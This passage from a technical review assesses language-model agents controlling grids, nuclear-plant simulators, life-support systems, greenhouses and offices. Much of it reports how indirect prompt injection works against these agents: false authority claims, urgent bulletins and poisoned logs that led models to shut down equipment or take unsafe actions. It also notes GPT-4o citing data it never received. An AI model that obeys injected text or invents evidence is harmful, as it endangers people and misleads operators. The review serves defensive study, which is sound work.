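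Written instructions were a poor substitute for the gate. When Xia described the independent check in the prompt, violations under wrong phase records went from four to one for Haiku, from one to four for Sonnet and from none to two for Opus. These changes may be due to chance. In each remaining violation, the approval satisfied the written rules, but rules simple enough for a prompt are less precise than the gate's statistical tests.

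In 7 of the 1,027 cases where an agent tried part of a request, the trial itself pushed the voltage slightly over the limit.

The agents' caution also reduced solar output. In the 23 safe cases with correct data, they released only 68 to 76% of the power requested, mostly because they approved requests in part. The script that trusted the estimate released 96% even with the independent gate. Adding the gate to the agents reduced their output by at most four percentage points, so most of the loss came from the agents and not from the gate. However, 23 cases are too few to estimate how much output a real grid would lose.

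### Making the check mandatory

The note suggests that an agent should not be free to skip the check. To test this, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the independent gate as a tool. In the voluntary version, the agent could submit a decision without using the tool. In the mandatory version, the grid accepted an approval only if it included a code that the tool had issued for those exact output caps.

When the tool was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Haiku still used it in 91% of the cases with false solar data, even though that data now always came with the misleading note. A tool that checks the whole request in one step may be harder to overlook than a set of meters that the agent has to choose from and interpret itself.

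Making the safety check mandatory did not reduce violations. Haiku caused 10 in 164 unsafe cases when the check was voluntary and 12 when it was mandatory. Sonnet caused 11 and 14, respectively. These differences could be due to chance. Apart from one case in which the trial itself slightly exceeded the limit, every violation followed an approval that the checker had verified. Nearly all involved wrong phase records, the checker's known weakness.

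Of the requests that the checker passed, 44 of 135 were unsafe when it had first tried a quarter of the request, compared with 1 of 119 when it had tried half. The comparison is uneven because the checker uses the smaller trial for riskier requests, but it suggests that a better checker would prevent more violations than a stricter rule about using it.

The requirement still protects against an agent that never checks. A script that ignored the tool caused 72 violations in the voluntary version and none in the mandatory one, where the grid accepted none of its approvals. For the two Claude models, the requirement reduced the safe output by five and two percentage points. A designer who cannot be sure that every future model will be as careful as these two may find that reduction acceptable.

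### Minutes for a reading, and no deadline

Xia's study covers one simulated local grid and one family of models, and the attackers did not adapt to the agents' own checks. In each test, the grid stayed the same while the agent worked, and the agent could take up to 16 turns with no deadline.

Xia notes that in practice a customer meter takes minutes to answer a request for a reading. The simulation included reading errors but no delay. If a reading takes five minutes, by the rule of ten the check suits conditions that take most of an hour to change. A passing cloud can change solar output much faster. The meter reading would be independent of the false data but already out of date when the operator raised the caps.

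A request to export more solar power can usually wait for a second reading, though some energy is lost during the wait. When a line is overloaded, there may not be time to wait, so an agent that handles overloads would need independent sensors with a faster connection, or a fallback that acts before the readings arrive.

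## Adversarial tests: deceptive messages to agents in a control room

An attacker can mislead an agent by writing to it, without falsifying any measurements. Control rooms receive regulators' notices, suppliers' bulletins, maintenance notes and comments on alarms, and an agent there has to read them. If one of them is deceptive, like the misleading note in Xia's grid study, the agent may do what the attacker wants. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

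Language models are vulnerable to deceptive messages because, as *SPA* (2026) explains, they receive instructions and data through the same channel of ordinary language. The harness joins the operator's orders, the procedure and the maintenance log into one text, and the model has to work out which parts to obey. In a conventional controller, a temperature reading is a number in a fixed place and can never become a command. For a language model, even a live feed can contain deceptive text. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) notes that measurements often come with text labels from other systems, and that an attacker may be able to change those labels.

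Models can confuse data with instructions even when nobody is attacking. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models by giving them cloud system logs and tools for running commands. Some of the logs were harmless, including reports of repairs that engineers had already finished. Llama 3.3 70B issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%, while the other six models did so in at most 4%. A plant agent that made the same mistake might open a valve because it read that a technician had opened it last month.

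Deceptive text works best when it resembles ordinary paperwork. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models that managed a computer network. Without defences, the models chose an unsafe action in 67.5% of cases when a document contained a blunt malicious order, and in 97.5% when it falsely claimed approval, authority or an emergency. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested models that wrote reports from supplier data sheets, chemical safety sheets and maintenance notes. A Claude Sonnet model never obeyed an order to override its instructions, but it put false information into its report in 45% of the trials designed to make it do so. An agent has to accept genuine corrections and approvals, so teaching it to ignore commands in documents solves only part of the problem.

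Urgency makes deception harder to resist because real emergencies also produce urgent messages, and checking a message takes time. In the steam-tank example, the agent has about 35 seconds to spare, and phoning a supplier to confirm an urgent bulletin could easily take longer. If it does, the agent has to either act on an unconfirmed message or ignore one that may be true.

### Five operators and six safety functions

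*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of agents in the control room of a simulated nuclear plant. Each team has a senior operator in command, a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a field operator and, in some runs, a safety adviser. One language model plays all the roles. The plant is a simple program with 14 variables, such as coolant pressure and reactor power. Fixed code blocks some actions and sends other high-impact ones to a rule-based stand-in for a human approver.

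The attacker can pose as an outsider, a colleague or a supplier, or send messages through a compromised assistant program, but cannot operate any equipment. The attacker can send up to ten messages per session and receives a short summary after each one of how the team and the plant reacted.

The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, including control of the nuclear reaction, removal of heat from the core and containment of radioactive material. An attack succeeds only if the plant loses one of them. Many other tests use a language model to judge whether a response was harmful, and the judge can be wrong. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the result from the simulator. However, they do not report how often teams lose a safety function without an attack, which matters because some sessions include a coolant leak that could itself cause the loss.

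They replayed 149 recorded sessions of attack messages against four models:

| Model | Sessions in which the plant lost a safety function | Sessions that defeated only this model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17 (11.4%) | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 (8.7%) | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 (12.1%) | 9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 (11.4%) | 8 |

At least one model failed in 50 of the sessions, and all four failed in none. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have almost entirely different weaknesses, but chance alone would produce a similar pattern. If the models failed independently at their measured rates, at least one would fail in about 55 sessions, and a session in which all four failed would occur only about once in 50 repetitions of the whole experiment. Each model also went through each session only once, so the same model might fail in different sessions on a second run.

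Some results hint at real differences. Attempts to suppress a pressure alarm succeeded against Gemma in 7 of 18 sessions and against GPT-5.4-mini in 1. Urgent messages were the most effective of the four types of attack against Gemma and Qwen, but not against the other two models. With so few sessions of each type, some of these gaps may also be due to chance.

### Why the two rankings disagree

Lee and colleagues also ran a larger experiment with two of the models, in which the order was reversed.

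| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks for each model, 574 sessions each | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Identical replayed attacks, 149 sessions each | 11.4% | 8.7% |

In the larger experiment, an attacking program wrote each message based on the team's reaction to the previous one. This design measures how well a model withstands an attacker that adapts to it, although the attacker may have been luckier against one model than the other.

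A replay removes that luck because every model receives the same messages in the same order. But a later message may respond to something that the current team never said or did. The messages may also work better against the model they were first written for. Lee and colleagues don't name that model, but it was probably GPT-5.4-mini, because the replay leaves out the one configuration in which GPT-5.4-mini almost never failed. If so, GPT-5.4-mini faced a harder test than the other models.

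The choice of sessions may help explain why both rates were lower in the replay. Lee and colleagues kept only sessions with at least three attack messages. A session ends when the plant loses a safety function, so this rule removed every attack that had originally succeeded with its first or second message. Almost all successful attacks took three messages or fewer.

The reversed order is based on 17 failures against 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in the larger experiment is too wide to be due to chance. The larger experiment, in which GPT-5.4-mini was the safer of the two, deserves more weight when the concern is an attacker who can watch the plant react. Replays are better suited to checking whether a change to one system has made it safer.

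### A safety adviser with the same blind spots

The safety adviser can warn the team but, in these runs, cannot veto an action. In normal operation with all optional guardrails on, adding the adviser cut GPT-5.4-mini's failures from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised Claude Haiku's from 33.3% to 43.1%. In the logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests from false authorities that the GPT adviser rejected. The adviser runs on the same model as the rest of the team, so a message that deceives the operators may deceive the adviser too.

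The other three settings do not show the same contrast:

| Plant | Guardrails | GPT-5.4-mini: no adviser | GPT-5.4-mini: adviser | Claude Haiku 4.5: no adviser | Claude Haiku 4.5: adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Off | 26.4% | 18.1% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| Normal | On | 20.8% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Coolant leak | Off | 23.6% | 40.3% | 40.8% | 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | On | 29.2% | 29.2% | 44.4% | 33.3% |

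Each percentage comes from about 72 sessions with a single random seed. The increase in Claude's failure rate from 33.3% to 43.1% amounts to seven sessions and may be due to chance. Across the four settings, the adviser slightly reduced the average failure rate for both models, from 25% to 22% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 39% to 36% for Claude Haiku. The results are weak evidence that an adviser makes Claude less safe, and better evidence that a benefit measured with one model in one situation may not carry over to another.

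The guardrails are rules outside the operators, such as checking a sender's signature or requiring a second person's approval. On average, they reduced GPT-5.4-mini's failure rate from 27.1% to 20.2%, while Claude Haiku's rose from 36.4% to 38.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the rules detect formal requests for action, and that the Claude team more often expressed harmful decisions in free prose. They did not test this explanation.

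Shayoni and colleagues found a much clearer difference between models when they added the same written safety instructions to each. Unsafe actions fell from 59% to 4% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 93% to 9% with Mistral 7B, but only from 96% to 64% with Qwen2.5 7B. A designer who changes the model therefore has to test the defences again.

### Requiring four models to agree

No session defeated all four models, so Lee and colleagues propose a panel that carries out an action only if every model allows it. They estimate its failure rate at 0% but call this a best case. They never ran the panel, and calculated the figure by counting the sessions in which four separate teams all failed.

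Each team operated its own copy of the plant, so the teams soon faced different situations. When one team took a fatal action, the other three did not vote on it, and a team that kept its own plant safe might still have approved that action. A panel also cannot veto a failure to act. During a coolant leak, the plant may lose a safety function because nobody starts the emergency cooling, and a rule that makes every action harder to approve increases that risk. Even if a real trial had no failures in 149 sessions, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%.

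A panel would also block more safe actions. If each of the four models wrongly rejected 5% of them and the errors were independent, the panel would reject 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

The panel's vote also takes as long as its slowest member's response. At the response time that Kirmayr and colleagues measured for GPT-5, a panel that included it would need about 23 seconds per vote, leaving no time for a retry in the steam-tank example. A panel makes more sense for an action such as disabling an alarm, where waiting is usually safe.

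### Newer models and trusted senders

*NRT-Bench* uses a simplified text simulator and small models that newer ones have since overtaken, and the attacks in its replay do not adapt. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) tested newer models in a more detailed simulation. A single agent ran the life-support equipment of a lunar base, with instructions to keep its four crew members alive. After a day of normal operation, deceptive messages began to arrive alongside truthful measurements.

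When the agent's instructions described the sender as a trusted source of assignments, GPT-5.6 shut down life-support equipment in 16 of 17 runs. GPT-6 did so in only 1 of 33. Habdank did not rewrite the messages for GPT-6, so the newer model may be better only at resisting attacks designed for older models. Claude Sonnet 5 never shut down the equipment in 13 runs with various descriptions of the sender.

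The outcome could depend on how the sender was described. Grok 4.7 shut down the equipment in all six runs when the sender was described as trusted, but in none of six when the same messages came from a peer. A warning to distrust unknown senders would not help if an attacker took over a trusted channel. Habdank recommends deciding outside the model which channels may change an agent's duties, and never letting retrieved text change a duty if violating it would be irreversible.

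GPT-5.6 usually switched the equipment back on after the air got worse, and only 1 of its 17 runs ended with equipment off. Grok 4.7 left it off until the end in all six of its runs, and in five of them at least one simulated crew member died.

In 70 of the 90 runs with a shutdown, the agent acted before the messages had named any equipment. A filter that searched incoming text for dangerous commands would have found none in those runs, so the system also has to check the agent's actions.

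### Checking the action instead of the message

Commercial filters did poorly even when the text contained explicit commands. In Shah's tests, Microsoft's filter detected 1 of 32 deceptive log entries and Google's detected none, although both detected the same text outside a log. Telling the models to report problems without fixing them worked better. The models carried out the planted command in 0 to 86% of trials without this instruction, depending on the model. When given it, seven of the eight models did so in less than 2% of trials, but Llama 3.3 70B still did so in 30%. The instruction suits an assistant that only gives advice, but not a supervisory agent, which has to act.

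Structured input and restricted answers also help, but some attacks still succeed. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on security logs. Their strongest defence marked log fields as untrusted data and limited the model to a fixed set of answers. It reduced the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%.

Shayoni and colleagues compared several defences on the same network tasks:

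| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Safety instructions (three versions) | 18–26% | 100% (one version tested) |
| Second call to the same model | 10% | Not tested |
| Block all configuration changes | 5% | 0% |
| Check the approval records | 0% | 100% |

The last defence checks whether someone has approved this exact change, for this device and at this time, regardless of what the message claims. It stopped every unsafe action in 240 cases, provided that the attacker could not alter the approval records. In a plant, this would work well for planned maintenance, but the response to a sudden fault, such as a stuck valve, would have no approval on file unless engineers had approved a range of emergency actions in advance.

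Another defence is to check the agent's decision against the state of the machine. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested this on an agent that schedules engine maintenance. Software estimates the engine's remaining life from sensor data, and a fixed rule decides whether it needs maintenance now, an inspection or nothing. A gate rejects any decision by the agent that differs from the rule's. Deceptive documents succeeded in 39% of cases without a defence, 29% with a defensive prompt and 0% with the gate. The 0% is true by definition, because the study counts an attack as successful only if the decision differs from the rule's. The gate does not protect other choices, such as which part to order.

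The same gate made false sensor data more dangerous. With only the defensive prompt, false data led to a harmful decision in 54% of cases. The rate was no higher because the agent sometimes chose a cautious inspection instead of the maintenance that the false data indicated. The gate rejected those inspections, and the rate rose to 88%. A second check, which compares each new estimate with the engine's history, lowered the rate to 12%. But an attacker who shifted the readings gradually could still cause false alarms at 64% of the points where the engines were healthy.

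Together, the two checks sent 8% of ordinary decisions to a person. Arunkumar and colleagues assume that each referral takes half an hour and costs $45, so referrals add an average of $3.60 per ordinary decision. A half-hour delay is acceptable for scheduling maintenance but not for controlling the steam tank, which would trip long before anyone answered.

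## Physical trials, operating systems and official guidance

Tests on real equipment are rare, even in buildings, where most mistakes only reduce comfort or waste energy. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, covers 15 papers on control. Twelve used only simulations, one used past data from a commercial building, and two came from trials in the same office. Some descriptions overstate the evidence. The developers of one hospital cooling system called their test a field study but ran it on a simulation fitted to the hospital's equipment.

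Physical trials also differ in how much authority the agent has. Some agents operate the equipment themselves, while others make suggestions that people carry out. In the latter case, a good result reflects people's judgement as well as the agent's.

### A greenhouse run by GPT-4o

Du and Chan cite a trial in which a language model operated equipment directly. In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) let GPT-4o run the heater and fan of a small greenhouse, a 150-litre acrylic box with one live plant inside. The heater supplied up to 100 watts in steps of 5%, and the fan was either on or off. GPT-4o received the inside temperature, the outside temperature and a target, then returned the two settings and a short reason. No inner loop corrected the temperature between responses.

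The researchers built three versions:

- **Prompt only.** GPT-4o chose the settings from the three temperatures alone.
- **Database.** It could also look up earlier experiments and see which settings had worked.
- **Prediction.** It could try out settings on a computer model of the box before choosing.

All three followed the changing target. The tools affected how GPT-4o used the equipment more than how accurately it held the temperature. With the database, it mostly ran the heater close to fully on or fully off. With predictions, it used many heater levels, but the temperature sometimes kept swinging near the target. The database version and one of the prediction versions had the smallest average errors, with a prompt-only version close behind.

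In some runs, Rasheed and colleagues told GPT-4o to prioritize reducing fan use over accuracy. Every version used the fan less, but the prediction versions then lagged when the target temperature fell, because the fan was the main way to cool the box. An operator who asks a plant agent to save energy could similarly discourage the one action that would cool the plant.

The same team compared GPT-4o with other controllers in *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025). Model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly calculates the best settings from a mathematical model, had the smallest average error. The errors of the GPT-4o versions varied widely. But the temperature sensor was accurate only to within ±0.5 °C, so the researchers found it difficult to call any controller superior.

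In the published examples of the database version, GPT-4o looked up settings from a six-hour run of model predictive control, a conventional method, so its low error is weak evidence that it could replace such a controller. Du and Chan see direct control by a language model mainly as a test of what the model can do unaided, and as useful in slow plants at most. Rasheed and colleagues do not report how long GPT-4o took to answer, so their trial provides no evidence about the effects of delay.

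### Mistakes that the records reveal

In one of the greenhouse examples, the box was at 28.4 °C and the target was 31 °C. GPT-4o found the dates of an earlier experiment, but its query for the measurements failed. It then set the heater to 75% and switched on the fan, citing "historical data" that it had never received. Kaynar and colleagues provoked the same kind of fabrication with faulty tools.

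The settings were probably wrong as well as unsupported. In the simplest physical model of the box, the net heating in watts is

H − ρ·c·F·(T − T_out)

where H is the heater's power, ρ·c is the heat that a cubic metre of air holds per degree (about 1,200 joules), F is the airflow, and T and T_out are the inside and outside temperatures. The fan moves up to 68 cubic metres an hour, or 0.019 a second, and it was 22.6 °C outside. The fan would therefore remove about 130 watts while the heater supplied 75. The box would cool towards 26 °C instead of warming to 31 °C, and even full heating could not reach the target with the fan on. This estimate assumes the fan's full rated airflow and ignores heat from the lamps, but it shows that a gate with one line of physics could have questioned the action.

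Rasheed and colleagues suggest a simpler rule, that the agent may act only if its query returned at least one row. This rule would have caught this failure, but not the half-complete tables that misled agents in the fault-injection tests. Rasheed and colleagues do not say how many of GPT-4o's queries failed.

Another example seems to contain a mistake that the researchers do not mention. The box was at 27 °C, the target was 30 °C, and GPT-4o tried four heater levels with the fan off. The table shows the temperatures predicted by two of the computer models, a neural network trained on earlier runs and a model that combines physical equations with a learned correction.

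| Heater level | Neural network | Physics with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.80 °C | 27.60 °C |
| 50% | 28.43 °C | 28.43 °C |
| 80% | 28.93 °C | 28.83 °C |
| 100% | 30.08 °C | 28.97 °C |

With the neural network, GPT-4o chose 80% heating. According to the published record, this level came closest to 30 °C, but full heating was about a degree closer. GPT-4o also cited the risk of overshooting, though the predicted overshoot was only 0.08 °C, far less than the sensor's possible error. The researchers shortened these records for publication, so the false statement may be theirs rather than GPT-4o's. They present the choice as the best of the options.

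The two models also give opposite predictions about whether an unheated box warms up or cools down. An agent that can consult only one of them cannot detect this, and neither could a gate that used the same model. Xia found the same problem of shared data in power grids.

### Heaters, robots and a car

Physical tests are hard to repeat. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, the researchers first tried their agent on two small heaters, with a fan blowing on one of them. The results were difficult to reproduce because the starting conditions, the surrounding air and the agent's response times varied between runs. A digital twin removed these variations and made the tests repeatable, but a working plant still has them.

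For robots and drones, Du and Chan mostly list demonstrations. One lets a language model call a drone's flight commands through the Model Context Protocol, and another turns spoken instructions into robot arm movements. They also cite demonstrations that attackers can use prompts to make robots controlled by language models take unsafe physical actions.

One successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. The car tests by Huang and colleagues are more useful because the researchers recorded the age of each plan and every intervention by the safety driver.

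### An office where people set the thermostats

In the longest of these trials, the model did not control the heating directly; people checked its suggestions and changed the thermostats by hand. *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 in early 2024 in an office in Yokohama, Japan, with seven heating units and about 19 people on a typical day. Every two hours, GPT-4 received the room temperatures, the current settings, the weather, an estimate of each unit's energy use, and comfort ratings from the staff, along with its own earlier suggestions and what followed them. It then suggested a temperature for each unit or suggested switching the unit off.

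The researchers chose two hours because the large room warms and cools slowly. At that pace, neither the model's response time nor the time for human approval matters much.

On the 13 days when GPT-4 worked from these data alone, the units used an average of 42.9 kilowatt-hours a day, 48% less than on comparison days. Comfort ratings improved by 26%. Another version, in which GPT-4 also received a description of a floor plan showing where people were, saved 35% and improved comfort by about the same amount. The savings remained after the researchers adjusted for outdoor temperature and the number of people.

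It is less clear how much of the saving required a language model. On the comparison days, the thermostats stayed at 23 °C, while GPT-4 often chose lower temperatures or switched units off. A simple schedule with lower temperatures might have saved much of the same energy. Sawada and colleagues cite a two-month trial in another office where model predictive control cut energy use for heating and cooling by 40%.

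Without the floor plan, GPT-4 sometimes switched off the heating in areas where people were working. Its only evidence that people were present was their comfort ratings, so it had none when nobody sent a rating. FirstEnergy's operators made a similar mistake in 2003, when they took a lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

The comfort score could easily miss this error because it averages only the areas that sent ratings, so people who were cold but did not respond had no effect on it. The version without the floor plan also saved more energy, and some of that extra saving may have come from cutting heating that people needed.

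### Unstable answers and small numbers

GPT-4's answers also varied when its input stayed the same. In a preliminary test with invented data, Sawada and colleagues asked it to cool four rooms to 22 °C. It requested more cooling for a room at 19 °C than for one at 23 °C, although the colder room needed none. It ranked the rooms consistently in only about 30% of the trials.

For the office, the researchers therefore limited the range of temperatures, ran the model ten times per decision and used the most common answer. Individual answers still differed by around 2 °C. That is a minor problem in an office, but in the steam-tank example, the temperatures that trigger the fallback and the interlock are 2 °C apart. Generating ten plans for the tank one after another, at 14 seconds each, would take 140 seconds, so they would have to be generated in parallel.

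Asking a model to justify each temperature from the data made its answers more consistent. In later tests on the recorded data, a single justified answer from Gemini 2.0 Flash was within 0.5 °C of the model's ten-run average more than 90% of the time. This measures only consistency, so a model that misread a sensor the same way every time would also score well.

The trial was also too short to rule out uncommon errors. It included 65 rounds of suggestions, five a day for 13 days. Even if none of them had been harmful, the true rate could be about 4.5%, or roughly one harmful round every four or five working days. People also checked GPT-4's suggestions, so the results do not show how it would have done alone.

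Other agents, such as Fu and Gabriel's power-plant assistant, only read data from real equipment. One experiment in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* used GPT-4o to correct a digital twin of a laboratory's climate system after researchers introduced a sensor error. The twin's typical error fell from 1.04 to 0.30 °C. A wrong answer from such a system can do harm only if someone or something acts on it.

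The table compares the trials in which a model's output affected real equipment.

| Trial | What the model could read | What it could change | Check or approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | Temperatures and target; in some versions, past runs or predictions | Heater and fan | None outside the model; the researchers list hard safety checks as future work |
| Two small heaters | Temperatures and target | Power of both heaters | Automatic validation, with retries |
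| Full-size car | Camera images and driving data | The car's path and speed | A safety driver who could take over |
| Yokohama office | Room data, weather, comfort ratings; in one version, a floor plan | Nothing directly | People checked each suggestion and set the thermostats |

The people who built or tested each system also reported its results. Two of the five researchers in the Yokohama trial work for Mitsubishi Electric, which makes heating and cooling equipment. Companies have less reason to publish a pilot they abandoned, and they may not report errors that an operator caught in time. Published trials therefore probably make agents look more reliable than they are. Published accounts of accidents have the opposite bias, because uneventful operation rarely makes news. Calculating a failure rate from either source would require a count of all the decisions an agent made.

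### What government cyber agencies advise

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary joint advice from nine government agencies in seven countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The advice covers language models and agents.

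CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems because they may be unreliable and can produce plausible but false information. Safety here means preventing physical harm to people or property.

In the steam-tank example, this clearly rules out letting the agent replace the interlock or change its limit of 85 °C. It is less clear whether the agent may raise the inflow to keep the tank below that limit. If the interlock works regardless of what the agent does, a bad decision about the inflow should result in a day's lost production, not an injury. If the extra liquid could overflow and burn someone, the decision affects safety. A designer therefore has to examine the consequences of each action, because the name of the tool call does not show whether the action could hurt someone.

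Industrial networks have levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. According to CISA, companies typically use language models at the business levels, sometimes on data exported from the plant. At levels 2 and 3, where the supervisory loop is, CISA mainly describes conventional machine-learning models that detect faults or advise operators. Most of the agents in the simulated plants and grids would therefore be closer to the equipment than language models usually are in practice.

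CISA prefers network designs in which the plant sends data out but the AI has no permanent connection back in, since an attacker could use that connection. An advisory system like the one in Yokohama fits this design. The design makes it harder to deploy an agent that changes setpoints through tool calls, because the agent needs an inbound connection that the designer has to protect.

For AI that does take part in control, CISA recommends several safeguards:

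- A person should be involved in active control, both for safety and because AI may be too slow.
- The process must be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation.
- Owners should set thresholds in advance for switching the AI off, and plan how to bypass or replace it.
- Logs should record the AI's inputs, outputs and decisions, under an identity that distinguishes it from people and other machines.

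Operators may become less able to take over manually as the agent improves. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails. Unless the plant schedules regular practice, an operator who has not controlled the tank by hand for a year may struggle to take over in the 70 seconds available. False alarms also distract operators and add to their workload.

CISA also advises owners to consider whether an established technique would work before they choose AI. For example, a simple rule could handle many of the pump failures in the simulated plants.

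Testing should begin on separate equipment, move to more realistic systems with real hardware, and only then reach the working plant. These tests should include response time. Xia notes that the US Department of Energy has released a testbed for evaluating agents in operational technology. If its clock keeps running while the agent reasons, such a testbed could help fill the gap between simulations that pause during the agent's reasoning and real plants, where the process continues.

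CISA's recommendations are expert judgements without measured failure rates. They date from December 2025, before many of the models in the 2026 studies were released. Better models may weaken the argument about invented information, but systems will still need a fallback for when a connection or a server fails.

### Human approval before a deadline

Human approval takes time that the agent also needs. In the steam-tank example, the monitor switches control to the fallback 70 seconds after the alarm.

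| Agent's progress | Time used | Time left for a person to decide |
|---|---|---|
| First plan passes the gate | 35 s | 35 s |
| One retry | 60 s | 10 s |
| Two retries | 85 s | None |

Thirty-five seconds may be enough for an operator who is already watching the tank, but very little for one who first has to notice the request, find the right screen and understand the fault.

The plan also becomes outdated during the wait. In the simulation, the inflow rises after 35 seconds, with the tank at 79.5 °C. If the operator takes another 30 seconds, the tank will have reached 82.5 °C, and the predicted peak of about 80 °C will no longer apply. The system could repeat the simulation and the check after the approval, but this takes 11 seconds and would leave the operator only 24. Alternatively, the system could run the twin with the longest permitted wait from the start. Approvals should have an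 expiry time, as commands should.

The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an approval request. If silence counts as consent, approval offers no protection when the operator is busy, which is most likely during an emergency. If silence counts as refusal, the fallback takes over, which is safer as long as the fallback can handle the fault.

Engineers can decide on urgent actions in advance. For example, they could approve raising the tank's inflow whenever the earlier condition holds (a hot tank and an open drain). Ordinary code can check that condition in about a second, and any other action would go to a person or to the fallback. CISA similarly suggests using safety thresholds, changes in the plant's state or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention.

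An operator who sees only the agent's data when approving a plan can repeat the agent's mistakes. If the data server has frozen at 76 °C, the plan looks reasonable to the operator too. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against alternative sources, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses. An operator with only seconds to decide can't walk to the tank, so the approval screen should show a reading from a separate sensor next to the agent's figure, with the time of each measurement.
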